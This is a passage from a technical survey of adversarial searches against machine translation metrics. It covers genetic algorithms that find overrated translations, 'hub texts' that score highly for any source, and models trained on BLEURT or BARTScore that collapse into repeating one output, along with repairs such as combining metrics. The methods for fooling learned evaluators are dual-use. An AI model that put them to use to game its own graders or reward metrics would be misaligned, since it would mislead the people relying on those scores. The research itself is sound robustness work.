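Jon describes the GAATME sets in his 2024 thesis proposal, but no published study appears to have used them to test another metric, or to have run the genetic algorithm against metrics from 2025 or 2026, such as MetricX-25 or a prompted language model. It is therefore unknown how easily this search would fool current metrics.

Some newer experiments come close to comparing how easily a search can fool different metrics. *Remedy-R* (2025), which introduces a metric that writes out its reasoning before giving a score, tested older metrics on deliberately strange inputs. COMET-22 gave empty translations 57 points out of 100 and copies of the source 70, while xCOMET gave them 74 and 82. These inputs are much simpler than anything the genetic algorithm produces, and a search could probably fool a metric that fails on them. *Mending the Holes* (2026) reports that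 reinforcement learning exploits various weaknesses in reference-free metrics, but a model in training explores different text from a search that edits one sentence.

The closest recent comparison is the REBEAL benchmark, in which Kim and colleagues damaged the reference and left the candidate unchanged. They counted how often a metric gave the candidate a higher score with the damaged reference than with the clean one:

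violation rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[M(h, r) < M(h, r̃)]

Here h is the candidate, r is the clean reference, r̃ is the damaged reference, and 1[…] equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. The benchmark has 705 segments for each of three language pairs and seven kinds of damage. All metrics are tested on the same items, and none of them was used to choose those items. Two native speakers per language checked a sample and preferred the clean reference in 99.8% of cases.

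The violation rate, averaged over the seven kinds of damage, was 15% for chrF, 12% for UniTE, 8% for xCOMET-XXL and 7% for MetricX-24-XXL. But the newer metrics did worse than chrF when the reference was in the wrong language. xCOMET-XXL violated the condition in 12% of these cases and MetricX-24-XXL in 14%, while chrF never did. These rates measure how a metric handles a bad reference, so they can't replace the GAATME rates, which measure how it handles a bad candidate.

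Testing current metrics on the existing evolved pairs would take little compute, because the compute-heavy search is already done and each metric only has to score two translations per pair. At WMT25, Lavie and colleagues found that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, while the reference-based baseline metrics were better at scoring individual segments. Evolved pairs test individual segments, so it isn't obvious which kind of metric would do better on them.

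Researchers could compare how easily metrics are fooled by submitting the 700 annotated GAATME results to WMT's yearly evaluation campaign. WMT accepts challenge sets in any language pair and gives sets of preference pairs as one example. Each GAATME result has a source, a reference and two translations, all about 30 tokens long, so the full set would come to about 84,000 tokens, well under the limit of one million per participant. However, metric developers may skip language pairs outside the official list, so some might not score a Czech-to-English set.

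## Searches that stay close to fluent text

Many of the errors that the genetic algorithm finds are ones that no translation system would make. Other researchers have limited the search to more plausible text. A restricted search can find fewer kinds of error, but they are closer to the errors in the translations that metrics ordinarily score.

### Choosing among a model's own translations

Amrhein and Sennrich selected translations from a fixed set of model samples. They trained one model to translate from German to English and another for the opposite direction, then drew 100 random samples for each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction. They used MBR decoding to choose one sample per sentence, with the samples themselves as references. They repeated this with different metrics and counted the errors in the chosen translations. Because the samples stayed the same, any difference in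 the error counts comes from the metric.

In one example, a German sentence says that a musician named Green left his band in 1970. The sample chosen with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, had the right year. The sample chosen with COMET-20 was "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." In another case, the sample chosen with COMET-20 misspelled the Algerian president's name, Tebboune, as "Tebboene".

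Amrhein and Sennrich used a program to find errors in numbers by flagging any number that appeared in only the source or only the translation. They then checked the flags by hand, because a correct translation can write a number differently, such as "15:00" for "3 pm". For people's names, they measured the overlap with the human reference on a scale from 0 to 100. COMET-21-MQM is a 2021 model trained on MQM ratings.

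| Method | Wrong numbers | Name overlap, German to English | Name overlap, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | – | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | – | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 4.4% | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 4.6% | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET-20 | 7.2% | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET-21-MQM | 16.6% | 58.2 | 53.3 |

The figures for names are rough, since even a second human translation reaches only 74 to 78. They show a clear weakness in COMET-20 only for translations into German. From German to English, COMET-20 did as well as BLEU.

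Part of the problem comes from the flawed stand-in references, so Amrhein and Sennrich also picked the sample closest to two human translations. From German to English, the overlap of numbers with the source for COMET-21-MQM rose from 82.4 to 91.4, which is about the same as for BLEU and chrF++. The stand-in references had therefore caused most of its poor result in that direction. From English to German, COMET-20 (88.8) and COMET-21-MQM (86.0) still scored lower than BLEU (92.1) and chrF++ (93.6).

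### How little a wrong number costs

Error counts depend on which mistakes the samples contain. For a more direct measurement, Amrhein and Sennrich made one change at a time to a translation and recorded how far its average score fell. The table shows the results for German to English, scored against two human translations. The last column is for a version of COMET-20 that they retrained on altered examples.

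| Change to the translation | COMET-20 | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| One digit replaced | −0.041 | −0.472 |
| Whole number replaced | −0.111 | −0.889 |
| One letter of a name replaced | −0.119 | −0.667 |
| Whole name replaced | −0.212 | −0.495 |
| One letter of a noun replaced | −0.410 | −0.614 |
| Whole noun replaced | −0.496 | −0.539 |
| German source left untranslated | −0.472 | −0.234 |
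| Unrelated sentence | −1.907 | −1.962 |

COMET-20 penalizes a misspelled noun ten times as much as a wrong digit. The penalty for a wrong digit is also small compared with the normal variation in scores between good translations. When Amrhein and Sennrich used the 100 samples as references, swapping one correct human translation for another changed the score by 0.111 on average, up or down. Replacing a digit lowered it by 0.024 in one translation direction and 0.011 in the other.

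In a test at WMT21, COMET usually scored a correct human translation above a copy with swapped numbers. The two texts were otherwise identical, so even a tiny penalty for the error was enough to pass. But when candidates also differ in wording, a slightly better phrase can raise the score more than a wrong year lowers it.

For the retraining, Amrhein and Sennrich lowered the human scores of the altered examples by 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 standard deviations, and the table shows the strongest version. With this model, MBR decoding chose translations with better numbers and names than with the original COMET-20 in both directions. The retrained model still did worse than both BLEU and chrF++ from English to German, and did better than only one of them on each measure from German to English.

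The retraining also had side effects. The new model deducts 0.889 for a wrong number but only 0.234 for a sentence left entirely in German. The deduction for untranslated sentences fell from 0.690 to 0.409 to 0.234 as the training penalty grew, perhaps because these sentences contain all the right names and numbers. The model also deducts more for a misspelled name than for the wrong person's name. Its training examples contained misspelled names but no swapped ones, so it may have learned to detect odd spellings without comparing the names themselves.

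The usual validation, which measures correlation with human rankings of translation systems, revealed neither the improvement nor the damage. The retrained models' correlation differed from the original's by at most 0.006 on average.

*The Inside Story* (2023) suggests that the weakness arises because COMET encodes the sentences separately and so cannot match a number in one against a number in another. UniTE can make this comparison, and tracing scores back to words located such errors more easily in UniTE than in COMET. In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) made metrics better at penalising specific critical errors by adding sentence-level features and word-level tags during training.

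However, joint encoding doesn't seem to be enough. When Kim and colleagues changed names in the reference, UniTE raised the candidate's score in 65% of cases and MetricX-24-XXL raised it in 23%, though the altered references may have inflated both rates.

### Looking for unfair penalties

Huang and Baldwin searched for the opposite fault, in which a metric penalises a translation too heavily. They started from 19,000 German-to-English outputs submitted to WMT in 2012, 2017 and 2022, and attacked BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET-20. They counted an altered translation as a successful attack if its score fell by more than one standard deviation while it stayed about as fluent as before.

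They measured fluency by perplexity, which shows how badly a language model predicts a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

Here n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Huang and Baldwin measured perplexity with the language model GPT-2 and allowed it to rise by at most 10.

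A fixed limit on the rise in perplexity is stricter for awkward sentences than for smooth ones. In a 20-token sentence, a rise from 20 to 30 means the text has become about 3,300 times less probable, while a rise from 200 to 210 means it has become only 2.7 times less probable.

Attacks on other language models usually also require the altered text to keep its meaning, which a second model checks by comparing sentence vectors. Huang and Baldwin left out this condition because a translation metric is already roughly a model of similarity in meaning. If the two models' scores conflict, the scores alone don't show which model is wrong. Huang and Baldwin relied on human ratings instead.

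One of their four attacks is a genetic algorithm that holds 30 candidates for at most 15 iterations. That makes at most 450 candidates in total, compared with 600,000 in Jon and Bojar's search. It edits candidates only by replacing a word with a near neighbour. The method comes from *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), which used the eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms far apart. In ordinary word vectors, "good" and "bad" can be close together because they occur in similar sentences.

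The space is still large, since with eight alternatives for every word, a 20-word sentence has 9²⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁹. The restriction mainly ensures that each step is sensible.

The four attacks produced 102,176 qualifying translations. The table shows the share of the 19,000 outputs for which each attack succeeded, with the three years combined.

| Attack | Edits | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET-20 |
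|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | a language model fills in, inserts or merges words | 99% | 99% | 21% |
| Genetic algorithm | near-neighbour substitutions | 74% | 77% | 12% |
| Input Reduction | deletions of words | 41% | 32% | 51% |
| DeepWordBug | changes to characters | 9% | 9% | 13% |

The genetic attack's success rate hardly depended on the year. It stayed near 12% for COMET-20 and between 71% and 80% for the other two metrics.

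### Did people agree that the penalties were unfair?

Ten fluent English speakers rated 2,800 pairs of original and altered translations for how well they conveyed the meaning of the reference. The raters saw both versions side by side with the changed words highlighted. Huang and Baldwin expected this to make the raters exaggerate the difference. In one pair, "I don't have an oven, just a large pot" became "I don't have an oven, just a large casserole". The COMET-20 score fell by 2.44 standard deviations and the human rating by 0.95.

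In 25 of the 36 combinations of three metrics, three years and four attacks, the metric's scores fell significantly more than the human ratings did. Chance alone would produce about two such results.

However, Huang and Baldwin kept only alterations that had lowered the metric's score by more than one standard deviation, and applied no such filter to the human ratings. Even a metric with purely random errors would tend to show larger drops than people in such a sample, because selecting large drops also selects errors that exaggerate them. The scales also differ. A metric's standard deviation is the spread of its scores on the original outputs, while a rater's is the spread of that person's own ratings, many of which were for deliberately damaged text. The result shows that a search can find overpenalised translations, but not that the metrics overpenalise a typical small edit.

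The correlations are less sensitive to how the scales were matched. On the 2022 outputs, CLARE and the genetic algorithm each lowered COMET-20's correlation with the human ratings by more than 0.4 and BLEURT's by more than 0.2. The 2022 translations were the best of the three sets, and the metrics had been trained mostly on earlier, weaker translations.

Huang and Baldwin also devised a test for BERTScore that needs no human raters. BERTScore can compare any two sentences, so they looked for altered translations that scored as close to the original translation but noticeably worse than it against the reference. One such change only added the word "good" to "a lot of Latin American ingredients". CLARE found these contradictions in 160 of 4,000 translations and the genetic algorithm in 45. The test detects only inconsistent scores, so a consistently wrong metric would pass.

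### Two kinds of robustness

In the genetic attack, scores dropped for 77% of translations with BLEURT and 12% with COMET-20. In Jon and Bojar's search for overrated translations, the rates without control metrics were 78% and 22%. The two experiments measure different properties, even though the rates are similar.

A metric that gave 100 to a translation identical to the reference and 0 to everything else would never overrate a bad translation if the reference was correct, but it would overpenalise every good paraphrase. A metric that gave every translation 80 would overrate all the bad ones, and no edit could lower the score a translation receives.

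COMET-20's weakness with numbers is a milder case of the second kind. Changing a digit hardly affects the score, so an attack that tries to lower the score this way will fail, and the metric will look robust. The same insensitivity means that a translation with the wrong year can be selected when COMET-20 is used to choose a translation. A low yield in Huang and Baldwin's search can therefore be a sign of the fault that Amrhein and Sennrich found.

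A high yield doesn't necessarily mean a metric is faulty either. COMET-20 was the most vulnerable of the three metrics to deleted words, but deleting words often removes part of the meaning, in which case the score should fall. Only the human ratings can show which drops were justified.

A single test set can check for both faults. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues built one in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026). In 1,031 of its pairs, one version contains a single error, such as "king" for "duke". In another 334, the change is harmless, such as adding the Chinese characters after a name. They tested newer metrics, including COMET-22, xCOMET, MetricX-24 and a prompted GPT model. All scored the original translation higher than an unrelated or shuffled one, but all missed some finer distinctions. MetricX-24 did best overall.

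The three searches compare as follows:

| | Jon and Bojar | Amrhein and Sennrich | Huang and Baldwin, genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | metric scores, initial candidates | metric scores, samples from a translation model | metric scores, word vectors, GPT-2 |
| Vocabulary | initial candidates, dictionary or wordlist | whatever the model samples | near neighbours of the words already there |
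| Fluency constraint | none | indirect, since a model wrote every candidate | perplexity may rise by at most 10 |
| Fault sought | overrating | overrating | overpenalising |

No search in the table is designed to find overrated translations that are both newly written and fluent. Recent work on a related problem shows how one might work.

### Building fluency into the objective

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) rewrites English source sentences to make them harder to translate. The method attacks translation systems, not metrics, but like the genetic algorithm, it produces nonsense when the search is unconstrained.

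It lowers the following loss:

loss = D + 20 · L_fluency + 50 · L_cohesion

D is the translation quality that the Sentinel model predicts from the source sentence alone, so a lower D means a harder sentence. L_fluency is −log P(acceptable), where the probability comes from a classifier trained to recognise grammatical English. L_cohesion keeps the candidates from drifting far apart.

The search also uses gradients to choose its edits, rather than mutating text at random. The gradients estimate, from one pass through the models, how much each possible replacement at each position would change the loss. Computing them requires access to the models' internals. In each round, the search tests about 3,200 promising edits and keeps the best, along with 15 random ones to preserve variety.

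Kalikman and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the text readable. The direct version replaces only whole words. It starts from the English wordlist that Jon and Bojar used, which has about half a million entries, and keeps only the roughly 10,000 words that are single tokens in the encoder's vocabulary. This removes most obscure words.

The first phase of the two-phase version also allows word fragments, and takes the hardest sentence it finds. The second phase lowers that sentence's perplexity under a large language model, Qwen 2.5-72B, over 40 rounds. In one run, the first phase turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". The second phase changed this to "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

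The table gives the average results. People rated the text and its translations from 1 to 5.

| Source text | Perplexity | xCOMET score of translations | Grammaticality | Plausibility | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69 | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Two words replaced by a language model | 119 | 0.86 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Direct version | 225 | 0.86 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
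| Two-phase version | 69 | 0.82 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The two-phase texts are as fluent as the originals when measured by perplexity, but human readers found them the least grammatical of all, below even the direct version, which has a perplexity of 225. This is another example of Goodhart's law. Perplexity is a reasonable guide to the fluency of ordinary text, but the clean-up phase optimised it directly and produced predictable text that people still considered badly formed.

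The gain in difficulty is also less certain than it appears from the xCOMET scores. The human ratings of translation quality come from only 25 source texts, and the 95% intervals for the original and two-phase versions overlap. Lowering an xCOMET score is easy if fluency doesn't matter. When Kalikman and colleagues replaced two words at random with other common words, the average score for one model's Czech translations fell from 0.89 to 0.60, while the two-phase search lowered it only to 0.73.

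Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to rewrite texts, with rewards for difficulty, grammar, similar meaning and similar length. The average COMET score of the translations fell from 0.63 to 0.48, and the rewritten texts had fewer grammatical errors than the originals. But with further training the model collapsed into repetition despite the extra rewards, producing the word pair "high high" 1,965 times. Zogaj and colleagues therefore had to pick an earlier version by monitoring variety and naturalness.

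A similar fluency term could be added to a search against metrics, for example

fitness = target score − λ · max(0, log PPL(candidate) − log PPL(start))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero as long as the candidate is no less predictable than the starting translation. The genetic algorithm could use this formula without gradients, although it would have to run a language model on every new candidate.

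In a search against a metric, a separate clean-up phase would also have to reject any edit that brought the target score back down to its starting level. Kalikman and colleagues dropped the difficulty term in their second phase and relied on the sentence staying difficult, but clean-up in a search against a metric could repair the error or remove the words that had raised the score.

A language model gives low probability to anything unexpected, including a grammatical sentence about the wrong person. A penalty for low probability would push the search away from such errors even when they fool the metric. A limit like Huang and Baldwin's allows these errors as long as they stay within it.

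## Single texts that score well for any source

The genetic algorithm fits each adversarial translation to one source and one reference. Other work has found a stronger failure, in which a single text scores well against unrelated sources and references. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe coming across such texts while training translation models to maximise a metric. Deguchi and colleagues, who found the jumbled string that outscores real translations on COMET-22, searched for such a text directly.

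### Minimum risk training

A translation model normally learns by raising the probability of each word in a human translation. Minimum risk training instead rewards whole translations for their metric scores. It minimises the risk

R(θ) = Σ_(x,y) Σ_ŷ P(ŷ | x; θ) · Δ(ŷ, y)

Here x is a source, y is its reference and ŷ is a candidate. P is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the candidate, and Δ is the loss, typically the negative of the metric score. The first sum runs over the training data and the second over all possible translations.

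*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015), which brought the method to neural translation, gives an example with three candidates. Their losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the risk is −0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83.

Nobody can sum over every possible translation, so in practice the second sum covers a small set of candidates. Let Q be their probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. In the simplest case, the gradient for one source is

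∂R/∂θ = Σ_ŷ Q(ŷ) · [Δ(ŷ) − Δ̄] · ∂ log P(ŷ)/∂θ

where Δ̄ is the average loss under Q. Each training step therefore makes a candidate more probable if its loss is below the average and less probable if it is above. In the example, the first candidate gains probability, the second loses it, and the third gets no push because its loss equals the average.

Like the genetic algorithm, the formula uses the metric's score but not its internals. The genetic algorithm starts a new search for every sentence, whereas the translation model uses the same parameters for all sources. If a text scores high for one source, training can therefore make the model more likely to output it for others too.

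### The hotel reviews

Yan and colleagues trained ordinary translation models between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They fine-tuned each model on one metric at a time, with 12 candidates per source, and kept the version that scored highest on that metric. The table shows the change in each score for English to German, as a percentage of its value before fine-tuning. BARTScore, which the earlier experiments did not include, rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it.

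| Metric optimised | Its own score | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +1% | +1% | +1% | +5% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | −3% | +13% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19% | −32% | −12% | +3% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the score became negative. Optimising BLEU or BERTScore changed little. Optimising COMET or UniTE lowered BLEU, but training did not collapse. Training did collapse with BLEURT and BARTScore, and BLEU fell to zero. The collapse was not visible in BLEURT's own score, which rose by 15%, about the same as COMET's 13% rise.

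The model trained on BLEURT had mostly stopped translating. Two German sentences, identical except for one capital letter, made up 35.8% of its 3,003 test outputs. One appeared 689 times (22.9%) and the other 386 times (12.9%). The text is a clumsy hotel review that praises the location and the staff, repeats itself, and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful".

BLEURT compares the candidate only with the reference, but the reference hardly affected the score here. The review scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against the letter "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

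BLEURT caused a similar collapse from English to Chinese, where BLEU fell by 97%, and a partial one from English to Finnish, where it fell by 51%. In the three directions into English, BLEU fell by only 1% to 7%. BARTScore caused a collapse in five of the six directions. From German to English, its two most frequent outputs were both "Mallorca!" repeated over and over.

### Why these texts and not others

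Yan and colleagues suggest two causes, one of which is skewed training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews with near-identical sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable", which makes this kind of text easy for the model to produce. BLEURT's training data comes partly from translation corpora, so the same skew may have affected the metric.

The other cause is the type of metric. BARTScore averages the log-probabilities of the candidate's words, and a language model can predict the next word of "Mallorca! Mallorca! Mallorca!" almost perfectly. A rise of 92% brings the score close to zero, the highest possible log-probability. When Yan and colleagues instead scored how probable the reference was given the candidate, they found universal suffixes, which could be added to a correct translation without lowering its score.

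The explanation for BARTScore is convincing because it follows from how the metric works, but the one for BLEURT is weaker. Skewed data can explain why the model came to produce a hotel review, but not why BLEURT scores that review highly against "123". Training on BLEURT did not collapse for German to English, which used the same corpus. Retraining without the hotel reviews would test the explanation. If the model then converged on another universal text, the reviews would have determined only which weakness in BLEURT it found.

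### Two repairs

The first repair adds the ordinary word-by-word training loss, called negative log-likelihood (NLL), to the metric-based loss:

L = λ · L_MRT + (1 − λ) · L_NLL

A model that produces the hotel review for every source gives almost no probability to the words of an unrelated reference, so its NLL is very high. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, the model trained on BLEURT kept its BLEU and BERTScore results and scored higher on the learned metrics. Stopping the original training before it collapsed gave larger gains on the learned metrics, but BLEU and BERTScore had already begun to fall.

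The second repair combines BLEURT with another metric. Adding BERTScore prevented the collapse and raised COMET and UniTE scores. Adding COMET instead raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%, while scores on the string-based and other untrained metrics stayed about the same.

Yan and colleagues checked for repetition with the entropy of the outputs,

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of the outputs taken up by sentence i. If all 3,003 outputs differ, H reaches its maximum of log₂ 3,003, or 11.55. The reference translations have an entropy of 11.55, and so do the outputs of the models trained on either pair of metrics. Training on BLEURT alone gives 6.58, which is as little variety as 96 sentences used equally often.

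The combined metrics therefore stopped the repetition, but entropy doesn't measure quality, and 3,003 different bad translations would also score 11.55. The evidence that quality improved comes from other metrics, not human ratings, and covers only English to German. UniTE was not part of the reward, but it uses the same pretrained encoder as COMET, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics with a common encoder tend to move together. The repairs also don't change BLEURT, so the hotel review will still score high on BLEURT alone.

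Combined rewards are still in use. *Translation with Thought* (2026) adds BLEU to the reward because its language models' BLEU scores dropped rapidly when COMET or CometKiwi was the only quality reward. Models trained that way wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. In *Mending the Holes*, models trained on reference-free metrics sometimes learned to repeat the whole source sentence. Copying works for any source, but it doesn't require a universal text because the output is different each time.

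### Why a metric can have a hub

Deguchi and colleagues (*Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Text*, final version 2026) call such a text a hub text, after hubness, the tendency of some vectors in high-dimensional spaces to be among the nearest neighbours of very many others.

The idea is easiest to see with a metric that scores by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. If the vectors of many texts are scaled to length one and m is their average, then the average similarity between two of these texts, counting each text's similarity to itself, is |m|². A vector pointing in the direction of m has an average similarity of |m| to the texts, which is higher because |m| is less than one. For example, if the texts have an average similarity of 0.49 to each other, this vector has an average similarity of 0.70 to them. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (Deguchi,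 Chousa and Sakai, 2026) shows that no other direction gives a higher average.

Such a vector exists for any collection of texts whose average embedding isn't zero. It becomes a practical problem if somebody can find a text whose embedding is close to it.

### Finding a hub text for COMET-22

COMET-22 scores with a neural network, so averaging doesn't give the best vector. Deguchi and colleagues looked for the text h that maximises

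Σ_(x,y) S(h; x, y)

where S is the COMET-22 score and the sum runs over the sources and references of WMT23. They tested the result on the 997 sentences of WMT24. The search has three steps.

The first step optimises a vector rather than words. It starts from the average of the references' vectors and runs 10,000 steps of gradient ascent, with the encoder and output layer held fixed.

The second step turns the vector into text with an inversion model, a network trained to reconstruct a sentence from its vector. For Japanese, Deguchi and colleagues trained it on a million sentences. The model generates 1,024 texts, and the search keeps the one with the highest average score.

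The third step is a local search. It tries all 250,000 tokens in the encoder's vocabulary at the first position and keeps the one with the highest average score. It then does the same at every other position, and repeats the full pass until no token changes.

The table shows the average scores on WMT24, with COMET-22 multiplied by 100. M2M100 is the small translation model used for comparison.

| | COMET-22, English to Japanese | chrF | COMET-22, English to German | chrF |
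|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 translations | 71.4 | 21.4 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| Step 1: optimised vector | 91.1 | – | 97.1 | – |
| Step 2: inverted text | 61.3 | 4.2 | 46.6 | 16.3 |
| Step 3: after local search | 79.1 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 12.6 |

For Japanese, the second step produces a readable sentence in which something called "Zabaraa" had been worrying about what characteristics it had. After the third step, the text contains the Czech word for "business", Burmese, Thai and Chinese characters, and fragments of Japanese. COMET-22 gives this text a score of 89.6 as a translation of "It's a year of transition for me."

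The hub text's lead over M2M100 is clear for Japanese. For German it is only 1.8 points, though this is about three times the standard error if the two sets of scores vary independently. The hub text's scores also vary less, with a standard deviation for Japanese of 6.9, compared with 15.4 for M2M100. M2M100's worst translation scored 14.7, while the hub text never scored below 42.5, so part of its lead comes from avoiding very low scores.

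M2M100 is a weak baseline. The hub text would have outscored at least six of the systems entered for English to Japanese at WMT23, but its 83.1 points were well below the best system's 88.2. This comparison also favors the hub text, because the search had used the WMT23 sentences for tuning.

### How high is 79 for an unrelated text?

COMET-22 scores almost any output above zero, so the hub text's score needs a baseline. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) provides a rough one by replacing the references for good translations with references for different sentences. The average COMET score fell to 55.8 for English to Japanese and 38.3 for English to German. The sentences come from another test set, and the version of COMET may differ.

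By this standard, the final hub texts score 23 and 30 points more than a text with the wrong reference normally would. The readable texts from the second step gain only 6 and 8 points. The local search produces most of the gain and most of the gibberish. Deguchi and colleagues correctly argue that the readable texts are harder to detect, but those texts also score 10 and 19 points below M2M100.

Gain and colleagues also found that replacing the reference lowered the COMET score by 43.5 points, while replacing the source lowered it by 4.2. A hub text for COMET therefore mainly needs to suit the references, which is easier because references in one language have a lot in common.

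It also suggests that a hub text should work less well in other languages. Deguchi and colleagues tested the Japanese one on three other language pairs from WMT23:

| Language pair | Hub text tuned for Japanese | M2M100 | Good translation, wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese to English | 63.4 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
| English to German | 62.1 | 66.0 | 38.3 |
| German to English | 60.7 | 75.6 | 42.8 |

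The last column comes from Gain and colleagues. The hub text no longer beats M2M100, but it still scores far above the level for a wrong reference. For English to German, it comes within about six points of the text tuned for that pair, which scored 68.4 on the same sentences, so much of the weakness is common to several languages.

### Local search and the genetic algorithm

Both methods change a text token by token to raise its score, but they differ in most other respects.

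| | Genetic algorithm | Hub-text search |
|---|---|---|
| Result | one text per source | one text for all sources |
| Access needed | scores only | candidate vectors and gradients in step 1, vectors in step 2, scores in step 3 |
| Starting point | 40 translations of the source | text inverted from an optimised vector |
| Changes | substitution, insertion, deletion, crossover | substitution only |
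| New tokens | random words from a pool | every token in the vocabulary |
| What survives | tournament winners in a population of 2,000 | the single best text |

The local search is more thorough than the genetic algorithm because it stops only when no single-token replacement can raise the average score on the tuning sentences. The genetic algorithm replaces tokens at random, so it may stop before finding a replacement that would raise the score.

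Such a thorough search is feasible because COMET-22 encodes the candidate separately from the source and reference. The program can compute the source and reference vectors once, encode each new text once, and combine its vector with all 2,074 source–reference pairs. Deguchi and colleagues report 140 replacements at 44 seconds each, or 1 hour 43 minutes in total on eight graphics cards. Their search encodes about 35 million texts to produce one result, while Jon and Bojar scored up to 90 million to produce 150 results.

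With a metric that encodes the candidate together with the source or reference, the local search would take about 2,000 times as much computation on the same data, and the first step would have no separate candidate vector to optimise. But joint encoding doesn't prevent hubs, because BLEURT uses it and still gives the hotel review high scores.

Like the genetic algorithm, the greedy search can miss a better text that is two changes away if either change alone lowers the score. The genetic algorithm's population can at least keep a slightly worse text for a while. The greedy search also can't change the number of tokens.

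In their later study of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same vector space, Deguchi and colleagues kept the best 5, 10 or 20 texts at each step of the search instead of one. This beat the greedy search on nine of ten models with familiar images and on all ten with unfamiliar ones. On one model, the average score for a single caption rose from 0.732 to 0.842, while human-written captions for each image averaged 0.759. The greedy results for COMET-22 may therefore understate how high a hub text can score. The vector from the first step scores 91.1 and 97.1, but there may be no text with a vector close to it.

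The same study found hub texts in models that agree well with human judgments. With one of these models, the hub text outscored the human caption on 90% of the images.

### Why COMET-22 looks robust in one test and not the other

A result counted only if it beat its starting translation, so COMET-22's rate of only 26% under the genetic search without controls is consistent with the existence of a hub text.

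The starting translations averaged 79.4, and the search raised the average to about 88. Even a text that scored 79 against every English reference would score lower than most of what the search found by improving real translations. Such a hub text would also be hard to reach, because the search would have to replace nearly every word of a good translation, and the intermediate versions would probably score worse than the translation and lose in tournament selection. The English wordlist also rules out texts in mixed scripts. The genetic algorithm therefore tests a metric mainly on texts close to good translations, and a hub text can be far from them.

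The runs with the largest control weight produced badly damaged translations, but COMET-22 gave them nearly the same average score as the starting translations. However, each of these texts fitted one particular reference.

COMET's stability in the experiments of Yan and colleagues has a similar explanation. Their training could only reward texts among the translation model's 12 candidates. A model trained on hotel reviews can produce a hotel review, but not a string of Czech, Burmese and Thai. They also used an older COMET model, which may not behave like COMET-22. They warn that a metric can pass their test and still have undiscovered faults.

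A hub text matters more when a developer uses scores to filter sentence pairs than when they use them to choose between translations. A good translation will usually score higher on COMET-22 than the hub text does for the same sentence. But if a program keeps every pair that scores above 75, the Japanese hub text will often pass, whatever the source, unless a sanity check removes it first.

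## Making metrics harder to exploit

Developers can make overrated translations harder to find by combining several metrics or by training a metric on deliberately bad translations. They can also add simple checks that reject some of these translations regardless of their score.

### Scoring with several metrics at once

Jon and Bojar also used their genetic algorithm to improve translations, withholding the human reference, using MBR decoding and adding the scores of several metrics to get the fitness. The table shows average scores for 150 Czech-to-English sentences. UniTE, BLEURT and Cometinho, a compact version of COMET, were not used to produce any of the results.

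| Method | COMET-QE-20 | BLEU | UniTE | BLEURT | Cometinho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first choice | 0.244 | 30.1 | 0.300 | 0.707 | 0.504 |
| Best of the 40 candidates by COMET-QE-20, COMET-20 and BLEU | 0.362 | 31.2 | 0.369 | 0.726 | 0.560 |
| Search with COMET-QE-20 | 0.555 | 13.2 | 0.032 | 0.602 | 0.184 |
| Search with COMET-QE-20 and COMET-20 | 0.478 | 24.3 | 0.344 | 0.696 | 0.507 |
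| Search with COMET-QE-20, COMET-20 and BLEU | 0.420 | 29.5 | 0.395 | 0.717 | 0.540 |

Each added metric lowers the COMET-QE-20 score that the search reaches and raises all the other scores in the table, because an edit now has to raise the sum of the scores. Suppose that replacing a pronoun with an invented name raises the COMET-QE-20 score by 0.10. If it also lowers COMET-20 by 0.06 and BLEU by 0.05, the sum falls by 0.01 and the edit will probably die out. But if COMET-20 falls by only 0.01, the sum rises by 0.04 and the edit can spread. A combination therefore protects against an error only if at least one of its metrics penalises the error heavily enough. BLEU helps because it shares no neural encoder with the COMET models.

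Compared with choosing the best of the 40 candidates by the same three metrics, the search raised UniTE scores but lowered BLEURT and Cometinho scores. UniTE uses the same pretrained encoder as COMET, so some of its rise may come from a weakness the two metrics share. BLEURT uses a different encoder, and its lower scores are no evidence that the translations improved.

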